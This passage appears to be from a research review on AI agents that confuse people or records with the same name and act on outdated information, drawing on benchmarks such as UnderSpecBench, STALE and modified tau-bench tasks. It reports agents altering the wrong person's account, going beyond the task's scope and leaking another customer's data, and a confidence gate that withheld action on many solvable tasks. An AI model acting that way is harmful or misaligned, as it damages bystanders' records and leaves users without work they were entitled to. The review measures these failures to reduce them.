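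Pavani and colleagues recommend using a stricter matching threshold for records with little information and rejecting a match when an identifier such as a phone number conflicts. On 864 restaurant records, these two rules raised cluster purity from 51.6% to 84.4%. Cluster purity is roughly the share of records grouped with others of the same restaurant.

An agent's memory can preserve a false match for a long time. The memory system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) links each name in a conversation to the known entity with the highest similarity score. *Time and Space* (2026) argues for keeping several candidates instead. In one family's data, "mom" means both the user's mother and her mother-in-law. Once the system has stored a wrong link, that link looks the same as a correct one.

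### Turning identity conflicts into tests

Suppose that Daniel Weber, born in 1980, asks an agent to cancel his gym membership. His father has the same name. A tester can build five tests from this request:

| Test | What the agent finds | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, different people | Two Daniel Webers, born in 1952 and 1980 | Cancel the membership of the one born in 1980 |
| One person, two spellings | "Daniel Weber" and "Dan Weber", with the same birth date and phone number and a membership each | Treat both as his, and ask whether to cancel one or both |
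| Missing identifier | Two Daniel Webers, and a request without a birth date | Ask for the birth date |
| Value attached to the wrong person | A note in his record that he has already cancelled, with his father's membership number on it | Cancel his membership and report the misfiled note |
| Decoy | His father's record matches the request on more fields than his own | Cancel his own membership |

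The refund task, with its two customers named Anna Berg, is an example of the first test, and ToxicBench's swapped column meanings resemble the fourth. The tester should also vary the order of the records, because otherwise an agent that always takes the first result could get every case right or every case wrong.

The decoy is the hardest to construct. Suppose the son has moved back in with his father and gives his birth date, current address and the household's landline number. His own record still has his old address and phone number, so it matches only on name and birth date. His father's record matches on name, address and phone number.

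If a phone number has the same weights as an address, the father's record scores 7.08 and the son's 5.57, so the method wrongly links the father's record and sends the son's to review. This happens because the method counts the address and landline as independent evidence, although people who share a home usually share both. If they count as one field, the father's record scores 4.18 and the son's 6.27. Ruling out records with conflicting birth dates would also prevent the error.

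### Should the agent choose, look further or ask?

When several records match a request, the agent should first look for a detail that separates them. If the records have different birth dates and the request gives one, the agent can choose by birth date. If only the user knows the detail that separates them, the agent should ask for it. Asking for something the user can't provide, such as an internal account number, doesn't help.

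*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict rule for agents that change records. Before acting on "Sophia Silva's reservation", the agent must see that only one reservation fits, get the user's answer about which one to use, or tell the user it is unsure while the action can still be undone.

This rule is stricter than weighing the expected harm of an error against the inconvenience of a question, which lets an agent act on a likely match when a mistake would do little harm. Weighing the two avoids needless questions, but it requires the probability that the match is wrong, which agents seldom know reliably. The strict rule doesn't require that probability, but it makes the agent ask every time if a search tool returns only the first match.

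Writing to the wrong record usually does more harm than reading the wrong one, because the agent can correct a wrong read with another lookup. If it cancels the wrong membership, it harms someone who isn't part of the conversation and may not notice for weeks. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) therefore rates reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending or updating as high, and deleting or cancelling as critical. A wrong read can still do harm if the agent repeats what it read to the wrong person.

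### UnderSpecBench: instructions with an uncertain target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents guess at a target. It contains 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool.

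Each task has four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of potential damage, which gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 in total. Target certainty ranges from instructions that name a unique object to instructions that use a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects. The environment and the correct action are the same for every wording of a task. A program compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task required.

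Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the target was unique and still acted in 59.5% when it was most uncertain. When they acted, they chose the wrong target in 9.6% of runs with a unique target and 75.1% of runs with the most uncertain one. Multiplying these rates shows that agents acted on the wrong target in about 7% and 45% of all runs, respectively.

These are the results for each system, as shares of all its runs:

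| Harness and model | Correct and within scope | Wrong target | Wrong target or excessive scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

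The agent crosses a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract reports 55.8–67.8%, which covers only runs in which the agent acted.

DeepSeek-v4 took the most correct actions and also acted on the most wrong targets, because it acted in 83% of its runs. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode but also acted on more wrong targets there, so asking more often doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

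Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but the potential damage barely affected whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would reach shared or production systems. Agents that weighed the potential damage sensibly would have shown a larger difference.

The low rates of correct action partly reflect the scoring, which counts a run that ends in a sensible question as unfinished. Ji and colleagues also switched off the confirmation prompts that many operators use. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, so stronger agents with human approval may make fewer mistakes.

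### Duplicate contacts, files and customers

Few experiments have given agents duplicate contacts, files or customers. Babu and Indukuri tested five models with six methods on 60 short tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer accounts and support tickets. The agents always chose the right tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they applied it to the wrong person or thing in 24–26% of runs.

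That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents that acted directly always failed when they had to tell calendar events apart by time, failed in 20% of runs when people shared a name, and never failed with similar documents or customer accounts. They also failed every task that had no unique answer, but only because the method didn't allow them to ask.

The other two methods let the agent hold back. One, a confidence gate, permits an action only when the best candidate is likely enough and far enough ahead of the runner-up. It eliminated wrong-entity actions but held back in 68.3% of runs. Only 8.3% of runs had no unique answer, so in 60% of runs the agent held back even though the task had a right answer. Babu and Indukuri report no needless questions, but they counted these only on tasks with a single plausible candidate.

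Zhao and colleagues tested how the search tool affects the agent by writing 16 requests, such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and varying what the search returned when two records matched. Acting without asking was always wrong in these cases.

| The search returns | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
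| The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record every time the search gave a count. Most of the 36 earlier agents usually didn't, even though most could report the count correctly when asked about it separately. They acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they had opened the second record and 73.9% of those in which they hadn't. This difference also appeared between runs of the same agent on the same request, so it can't be due only to more careful agents opening more records. gpt-oss-120b opened the second record less than 10% of the time at low reasoning effort and more than 90% of the time at high effort.

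A user's assurance that only one record matched made agents more likely to act when they shouldn't have. Among 18 agents that reliably act when one record matches, adding "There is only one" to the request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the search found two.

When the search returned only the first record, the newest models did no better than the others. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better before it asks a question, because an agent whose lookups return the same thing whether one record matches or two must act equally often in both cases. When the search gave a count of matches, telling agents to ask if a description fit several records lowered the rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first record, the same instruction made agents hesitate about as often when there was no duplicate as when there was one.

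### A second customer in τ-bench

τ-bench's shop has this kind of search tool. It looks up customers by name and zip code and returns the first match. The flaw never affects the original tasks, because no two of the 500 customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 earlier agents. When the search returned the other customer first, the agents changed that person's account in 23.2% of conversations, usually without having expressed any doubt. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40.

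They then gave the simulated user a street address to provide on request and compared four search tools. The averages below cover both orderings of the two customers. With only one customer in the data, agents completed 66.0% of the tasks.

| The search returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
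| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the user's street matches one | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match reduced wrong writes, but agents often read both profiles and repeated details from the wrong one. When part of the street was hidden, agents instead leaked the other customer's street through a question. In nearly two-thirds of eligible conversations, the agent named that street when it asked the user to choose between two addresses.

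The street check avoids both problems, but its design guarantees its zeros because it never returns the other account to a truthful user. Someone who lied about their street could still get into that account, so a real shop would also need to verify the customer's identity. Zhao and colleagues also found that tools like τ-bench's are uncommon. Of the 418 lookup tools they surveyed, only four clearly return the first of several records that can share a search key.

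Neither these experiments nor UnderSpecBench tests for the opposite error, in which a customer has two records and the agent overlooks the second. The test with two spellings would check for this error.

### Binding a name to an identifier before the query

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, August 2026) proposes that agents work out which person or thing a question refers to before they query company data. Suppose a user asks how many open orders Acme Corp has. If two customers have that name, a query by name can return a normal-looking number that counts the wrong company's orders or adds both companies' orders together.

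Under the proposal, the agent first finds the matching customers that the user has permission to see. If there is exactly one, it uses that customer's identifier in the query. If there are several, it asks the user which one they mean, and if there are none, it stops. Checking permissions first keeps the agent from naming customers the user isn't allowed to know about. A separate registry translates the identifier for each database, because a billing number from one may not identify the customer in another.

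This is a design argument with little experimental support so far. In Ahmed's test of 21 questions about synthetic data, an agent that queried the data directly reached the correct outcome 43% of the time, compared with 95% for the full design. But the full design also added permission checks, query validation and the option to refuse, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the identifier step.

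The street check is better evidence for the general idea, because it also withholds the account until a detail identifies the customer. But if an agent binds early to the wrong identifier, every later query returns data about the same wrong company, so the results agree with one another. The agent should therefore tell the user which customer it chose. The agent also can't tell from one company's identifier which other companies belong to it, and often can't tell from their names either. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) shows this for subsidiaries with unrelated names.

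## Can agents tell that information is out of date?

A record about the right customer can still mislead an agent if the facts have changed since someone wrote it. There are four cases to separate, which differ in where the current value is.

| Case | Example | Where the current value is |
|---|---|---|
| A later remark overtakes a stored memory | A user said that they cycle to work, and later mentions that their leg is in a cast | In another memory entry |
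| A file changes after the agent has read it | The agent reads that orders from $100 ship free, and a colleague then lowers the threshold to $50 | In the file |
| An old record or document is still in circulation | The refund agent reads a cached copy of the order from 10 June | In the live record |
| A fact learned in training has changed | The model learned the name of a chief executive who has since left | On the web or in another outside source |

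The best experiments cover missing and contradictory information. Tests that include outdated records usually mix them with other defects, as ReliabilityBench and AgentCheck do, so there is little evidence on how agents handle outdated records alone.

### Why staleness is hard to see

An outdated statement was true when someone wrote it. It has the right form, comes from a sound source and agrees with other records of the same age, so checking it against those records won't show that it is outdated. ToolMaze's absurd values are obviously wrong, but the entry "lives in Seattle" looks the same after the user moves as it did before.

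People also rarely announce that something they said earlier no longer holds. A user who has moved may ask for help setting up utilities in Portland, and the assistant has to infer that they have left Seattle. Many memory systems retrieve the entries that most resemble the question, so they can return the old statement instead of the newer one. For example, a question about commuting resembles an older entry about cycling to work more than a newer entry about a leg in a cast.

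### STALE: later news that invalidates a memory

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user makes a statement and later says something that invalidates it without denying it. Language models wrote the scenarios and people reviewed them. The two statements appear in a history of 50 conversations, about 152,000 tokens in total, and the other conversations are about unrelated matters.

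In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, as with Seattle and Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another. In one sample, the user loves their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that the doctor wants the leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. Three questions then probe what the agent makes of this:

| Probe | Question | Answer that passes |
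|---|---|---|
| Which state holds | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognises that this has probably changed |
| False premise | Since the user enjoys the bike commute, what new scenic route could they take tomorrow? | Questions the premise or mentions the cast |
| Behaviour | The user has to be at the office tomorrow morning. How should they get there? | Suggests a taxi or something else that works with a cast |

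The table below averages the two halves of the benchmark. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that store the history and retrieve parts of it, while the plain models read the history directly.

| System | Which state holds | False premise | Behaviour | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
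| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the best result in May 2026 apart from that of CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype. It recognised 92% of the changes when both statements concerned the same attribute and 69% when it had to infer one change from another. ClawArena's updates caused similar trouble when they changed the meaning of earlier evidence.

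Nearly every system failed when the question contained a false premise. In ordinary use, an agent could reasonably assume that a user who asks for a cycling route is able to cycle. That assumption is harder to justify in STALE, because someone else asks the question on the user's behalf, and the researchers dated the question so that the user's new state should still apply.

Some scenarios, though, require the agent to infer more than the evidence clearly supports. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The user may have moved or may be on holiday. The scoring partly allows for this, since an agent passes the first probe if it recognises that the old information may no longer be true.

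That leniency is also a problem because STALE has no scenarios in which the old memory is still valid. An agent that answered every question with a warning that things may have changed would pass the first probe and probably the second. The scores therefore measure how often agents detect outdated memories, but not how often they wrongly doubt valid ones. The behaviour probe is harder to pass this way because the judge, another language model, rejects vague advice. The judge may even be too strict, since on 80 behaviour answers that people also graded, it rejected seven that they accepted and accepted none that they rejected.

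An agent can also give suitable advice without recognising the change, for example by recommending a taxi to everybody. *MemConflict* (2026), a test of six memory systems, likewise found that a correct final answer and awareness of the conflict don't always go together.

### Finding the new fact is not enough

LightMem's results help show where the failure occurs. When questions asked directly which state holds, LightMem's 20 retrieved entries included the new statement in 77.5% of cases, but the old statement ranked first in 88.2% and the new one in only 5.2%. For the behaviour questions, LightMem retrieved the new statement in 67.8% of cases, and the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases.

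The problem starts when a new statement arrives and LightMem compares it with three entries in memory. These included the old statement in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged only 3.3% of those old entries to need an update. Both statements then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the model said so when asked directly. But when the question requested local resources in Seattle, the old entry ranked first, the best Austin entry ranked tenth, and the model gave advice about Seattle.

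A model can also update only part of an outdated entry. *StaleBench* (2026) studies how memory libraries leave outdated entries behind. In its tests, a smaller model relabelled an old entry but left its text unchanged, while a larger model rewrote the text with the current value.

When new information comes in, CUPMEM uses a language model to look at the older entries that the information might affect, including entries on other subjects, and decide whether each one still holds, is outdated, needs replacing or has become uncertain. The agent later answers only from entries kept after this step. With the same underlying model, CUPMEM raised the false-premise score from 0% to 76.5%, but the behaviour score reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini's. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of attributes, such as health and commuting, which may not cover what real users talk about.

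*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) offers an explanation for the low behaviour scores. Suppose the user who moved to Austin asks for weekend ideas, and the agent drafts a list of outings around Seattle. The draft never states where the user lives, so a checker that looks for false claims about the user finds none. Sun and He define a draft as dependent on an attribute if changing the attribute's current value would change the substance of the draft. Their checking models caught 44–100% of the outdated assumptions when the question or the draft stated the old fact or took it for granted, and 6–38% when the request was open-ended.

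Their system therefore works in the opposite direction, starting with a list of what has changed about the user. For each change, it finds a dated quotation for the old value and another for the new one. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation comes from a single memory entry and that the quotation for the new value is later. A model then checks whether the draft fits the current value and rewrites it if it doesn't.

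With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, this method scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version of the system. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the method rather than extra computation. Gemini's 55.2% is no longer the top score, but these systems combine a newer model with retrieval and auditing, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The method brought no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios that Claude wrote.

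### Files that change after the agent has read them

An agent that reads a file keeps a copy of the text in its context, and that copy doesn't update when the file changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tests how agents behave after such a change. In its opening example, an agent that maintains a shop's software reads that the threshold for free shipping is 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent wrongly says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

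The main experiment used 40 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The researchers stored the documents as files and, before each run, changed one or more of the sentences that the answer depends on, for example by altering a name or a date. As soon as the agent had read an altered sentence, the test software restored the original, so the agent's copy no longer matched the file. A correct final answer meant that the agent had not relied on the altered version.

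The agent worked under one of these conditions:

- **No warning:** nothing tells the agent about the restoration.
- **Alert:** the next tool return carries a line saying that the file has been modified.
- **Required differences:** a tool shows the old and new text side by side, and the agent can't submit an answer until it has looked.
- **Concord:** the researchers' own software tracks which file each reading came from. After a small edit it corrects the copy in the context, and after a large one it removes the copy and tells the agent to read the file again.

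Each model's column shows the number of correct answers out of 40.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, three models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |
| No warning | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Required differences | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

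We learn little about an agent's judgement when it fails without a warning, because nothing in its context had changed and only an agent that rereads files out of habit would find the error. Runs with an alert are a better test. The alert helped GLM 5.2 mainly when the agent then reread a file: it answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs where it did so, compared with 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22 runs, the alert came only as the agent tried to submit its answer, when it had already settled on one.

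Showing the differences helped more than the alert but used 59% more tokens. GLM 5.2 still answered nine questions wrongly after seeing both versions, although it got all 40 right when the files were never altered.

Concord's perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The prototype monitors the tool that edits the files, so it would not detect a change made by another program. It also can't correct a plan or summary that the agent has already written from the old text. The test had only 40 tasks, and a system with a true failure rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. The result still suggests that the harness is a good place to solve this problem, because it can record where each piece of text came from and check for changes without relying on the model to notice that the text may be out of date.

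### An obsolete fact beside the current one

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of having an old fact in view. The test used a memory of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For example, if an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the right answer is Kyd. The prompt explained this rule to the model.

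For each of 74 questions with an obsolete version, the model read two sets of four statements. One set contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

| Model | Current and three unrelated | Current, obsolete and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

The obsolete statement turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones across the two models. Each time, the model gave the obsolete value, even though it also had the newer statement and the rule for choosing between them.

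Retrieving more statements didn't help either. In the ordinary version of the task, where a search picks the statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 of 100 questions correctly when given about four statements and 32 when given about 34. The current statement was included every time. Retrieving more text to be sure of catching an update can therefore make the answer worse.

An earlier prompt had encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. It did so on 38 of the 74 questions when the obsolete statement was present and on 34 when it was absent. Because it abstained almost as often without a conflict, its abstentions were not a sign that it had noticed one.

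These results may reflect how familiar the answers are to the model as much as how old the information is. The obsolete values usually match the real world, while the current ones are invented, such as Harare as the capital of France. Without any statements to read, Qwen2.5-7B gave the invented value for none of the 74 questions, but correctly answered 19 of the 26 questions that had no obsolete version. The model may have chosen Beaumarchais because it learned that answer in training. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names to separate the two explanations.

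The file experiment has the opposite bias because the restored text is the real fact. A model could recover by remembering that fact, which may explain some of the correct answers models gave without a warning. Neither study shows how agents treat an old and a new value that are equally familiar.

The first column of the table is encouraging for facts learned in training. When instructed to follow a single clear statement that contradicted what they had learned, both models did so. They did worse when the context also repeated the old fact. A search agent that looks up a company's chief executive will often find old and new pages together, so it is likely to face this harder condition, usually without numbers to show which page is newer. Both models are small, and *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that reliance on outdated memory varies with model size, so the percentages may not carry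 over to larger models.

### Memories that depend on a changed one

A change can also undermine conclusions the agent drew earlier. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the agent should reconsider its restaurant suggestions and its assumptions about the commute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose storing links between memories so the agent can trace these effects.

Suppose the agent's memory records that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. This supports the claim that Hotel X suits the trip, and the agent has used the claim in a decision to book there. Then it learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI proceeds as follows:

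1. A language model compares the news with the stored memories and finds that it replaces the one about rooms. PACMI marks that memory as superseded.
2. Ordinary code follows the links. The claim that the hotel suits the trip now needs verification, and the decision to book remains only as history.
3. When a question arrives, the search favours active memories, or older ones if the question is about the past.
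4. A language model checks whether the question assumes something that PACMI has marked as superseded. If so, it gives the agent both the old and the current fact.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of news and three questions. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Method | Current state | False premise | Past state | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
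| Search by similarity | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Rewriting old memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| A-MEM-style, which links related notes | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers and the A-MEM-style system made 29, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. But most of the gain comes from the premise check in step 4. Without it, PACMI answered only 50% of the false-premise questions correctly. Without the step that follows the links, the main idea of the method, its errors rose from 3 to 11. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

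The links had little chance to affect the results, because the agent could read five entries at a time from only six memories and the news, so it usually saw the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, whereas a working agent would have to infer them from text. Every memory linked to the changed one really was affected, so the test can't show how often PACMI would discard a conclusion that still holds. For example, if the user moves but their taste in restaurants stays the same, the agent should keep that memory.

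### Questions about the past

The row for rewriting memories in place shows why an agent shouldn't just overwrite old facts. The system failed 58 of the 100 questions about the past. In one case, the user had lived in Berlin before Singapore. The system replaced "Berlin" with "Singapore" in its memory, so it couldn't answer when asked which city came before Singapore.

"Berlin" is the correct answer to that question, so a test must not count it as use of an outdated fact. The same holds for an answer that mentions the old value to correct it, such as "you used to live in Berlin, but you have moved". Many ordinary tasks also require old values. If the kettle in the refund task cost $60 in May and costs $75 now, the customer should get back $60.

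A scorer that searches the answer for the old value would get all of these wrong. It would also reward systems that delete their history. Stale use means treating the old value as current, so a tester has to record the time each question refers to. Wang and colleagues follow this principle and count retrieved outdated material only when the question is about the present.

### When is it worth looking again?

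An agent can't recheck every fact before every step, so it needs some idea of how quickly each one goes out of date. If a fact changes at an average rate *r*, the probability that it has changed at least once after a time *t* is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

This probability can go into the earlier rule for asking a question. With *C* as the cost of acting on an outdated value and *q* as the cost of looking, the agent should look again when

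*P* × *C* > *q*.

Suppose a shop changes the price of a lamp once every 50 days on average, so *r* is 0.02 per day. If the agent read the price five days ago, the probability that it has changed since then is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. If quoting an old price costs the shop $20, the expected loss is $1.90, so a 5-cent lookup is clearly worth it.

Solving for *t* gives the age at which a recheck starts to pay:

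*t* = −ln(1 − *q*/*C*) / *r*.

Here are some invented examples:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Cost of an outdated value | Cost of looking | Look again after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lamps in stock | 2 days | $10 | $0.05 | 14 minutes |
| Price of the lamp | 50 days | $20 | $0.05 | 3 hours |
| Customer's address | 5 years | $30 | $2, because the agent has to ask | 4 months |
| Name of a chief executive | 7 years | $5 | $0.05 | 26 days |

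The age of a fact learned in training is counted from the end of the training data, usually months before anyone uses the model. With these numbers, an agent should therefore always look up who a chief executive is. If looking up a fact is worse than getting it wrong, as with the colour of a parcel when nobody cares about it, the agent should never look it up.

The formula assumes that changes come at random and at a steady rate, but many don't. A leg cast comes off after some weeks, and a shop may change all its prices on the first of the month. An agent that knows such a date should use it. The formula also counts a price as changed even if it has since returned to its old value.

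Checking also has to reveal the current value, and fetching the same cached copy again doesn't do that. Somebody also has to estimate how often the value changes, which an operator can do from past records. If 40 of 200 customers changed their address once during a year, the rate is about 0.2 changes per customer per year.

Finally, the formula uses only the age of the information, not anything the agent has learned since. A remark about a new lease makes a change of address far more likely than the average rate implies. After an alert that a file has changed, *P* for the file as a whole is 1, and rereading it takes very little effort. GLM 5.2 reread the file in 18 of its 40 runs with an alert.

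## Do results from planted defects hold in real use?

Nearly every failure described so far began with a defect that a researcher planted. Real defects may be subtler and rarer. Real databases are also larger than most test tables, and newer models have replaced many of the models tested. A model may also recognise a planted anomaly as a test.

These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. A paired run shows that a particular defect makes a particular agent fail, however rare that defect is. Kaynar and colleagues' controlled comparison, for example, shows that partial data mislead their agents, but it doesn't show how many false totals a company should expect next month. To predict that number, the company needs to know how often its data are partial and whether its own agent handles natural gaps as badly as planted ones.

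### Are planted defects too crude or too frequent?

Some planted defects are crude, such as the negative item counts in ToolMaze. An agent that misses these will probably miss plausible errors too, so it may fail more often in real use than in the test. Other planted defects look just like natural ones. In one *AgentCheck* scenario, five agents asked a tool for India's current population and got the 2011 census figure. Three reported it as current, while the other two read the year in the record and gave the latest figure.

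Planted defects can also be harder to notice than natural ones. A tester usually alters one field in an otherwise perfect record, whereas a failed update in a real shop can damage many records at once and give the agent more chances to notice. But models accept an error more readily when they find it plausible, and natural errors are probably more plausible than random ones. Tests with planted defects may therefore overstate or understate how often agents fail in real use.

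Tests also contain far more defects than most real work does. This needn't distort the failure rate for each kind of defect, because agents usually start each run with no memory of the others. But it can make a remedy look better than it is. Suppose a warning to distrust tool results raises success by 20 percentage points on tasks with defects and lowers it by 3 points on tasks without them, because the agent now doubts correct data. The warning raises overall success by 8.5 points if half of the tasks have defects, but lowers it by 1.9 points if only 5% do. It helps only when more than about 13% of tasks have defects.

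### Everyday requests in untidy folders

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started from about 10.5 million anonymised user requests to personal AI assistants. They grouped similar requests and had a language model write a short scenario for each of 233 groups. Independent developers then built 100 tasks from these scenarios, each with a folder of files such as emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. The median folder holds 188 files, and some contain outdated information. The kinds of request are therefore real, but the developers invented the files and the defects in them.

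In November 2026, twelve models did the tasks in up to five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each, for a total of 53,100 runs. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its task. The last column shows the single-attempt score after the researchers removed the criteria about outdated information.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | One attempt, outdated-information criteria removed |
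|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 34.8% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on about half the tasks, failed all three on about a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, it would have passed all three on only 24% of tasks (0.625³), so it passes some tasks reliably and fails others reliably. Some of the mixed results may come from the language model that judged most tasks. When it repeatedly judged 40 unchanged submissions, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

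Across all twelve models, between 6% and 14% of runs failed only because of the criteria about outdated information. Some of these criteria also require the agent to say that a record is out of date, so an agent that ignored an old train journey without saying it was out of date would fail them. These percentages therefore don't measure how often agents acted on old facts.

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for dinner. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email from the owner says it is closed that night for a private party. Another restaurant has a free table, but at a different branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but they may not have done so by detecting the outdated and misidentified information. The folder also contains a confirmed booking at the right restaurant and a chat message saying to use any existing booking, and an agent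 could follow these without comparing the conflicting records.

Agents did much worse when they had to reconcile freight charges. Koc and colleagues report that 214 of 531 runs (40%) failed the criterion that prohibited recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a payment for May that included June's charges. Seven of these runs left no files. The 40% combines all twelve models, so it isn't the failure rate of the best ones.

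ShellBench can show that current agents fail at untidy everyday work. Because it has no clean version of either task, it can't show how much of the failure comes from conflicting records rather than the work itself.

### Company databases that don't match

The Data Agent Benchmark copies defects that companies have described. Researchers from Berkeley, the University of Washington and Hasura developed it after interviewing customers of PromptQL, a data agent Hasura sells, in six industries. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers' systems often used different identifiers for the same thing and buried important facts in free text.

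The customers' data were private, so the researchers took tidy public datasets and planted disorder that follows patterns from real companies. For example, book number 123 becomes "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and the agent has to work out that these are the same book.

The first version had 54 questions on 12 datasets, and the best of five models, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% correctly on a single attempt. The enlarged version has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and GPT-5.5 leads with 57%. The questions and harnesses differ, so the rise doesn't measure progress.

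Ma and colleagues normally gave agents hints about the disorder they had introduced. Removing the hints changed success very little:

| Model | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% |

Hints had two opposite effects that the averages don't show. On data about US government spending, agents without hints never discovered that the identifiers were corrupt, made fewer tool calls and gave wrong answers. On one question about sales records, the hint described a defect that affected other questions but not this one. An agent that had found the right answer assumed it must be wrong and replaced it. A test of warnings that includes only degraded tasks would miss this kind of harm.

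A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause, attributing 11% to the choice of data, 31% to a wrong plan and 57% to a mistake in carrying out the plan. A human reviewer fully agreed with its labels on 20 of 30 runs, so these shares are rough. Still, they suggest that agents often find the right records and then combine them badly. The main experiments don't include the same questions on the original, tidy data, so they can't show how much the disorder lowered success.

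### Replaying failures that nobody planned

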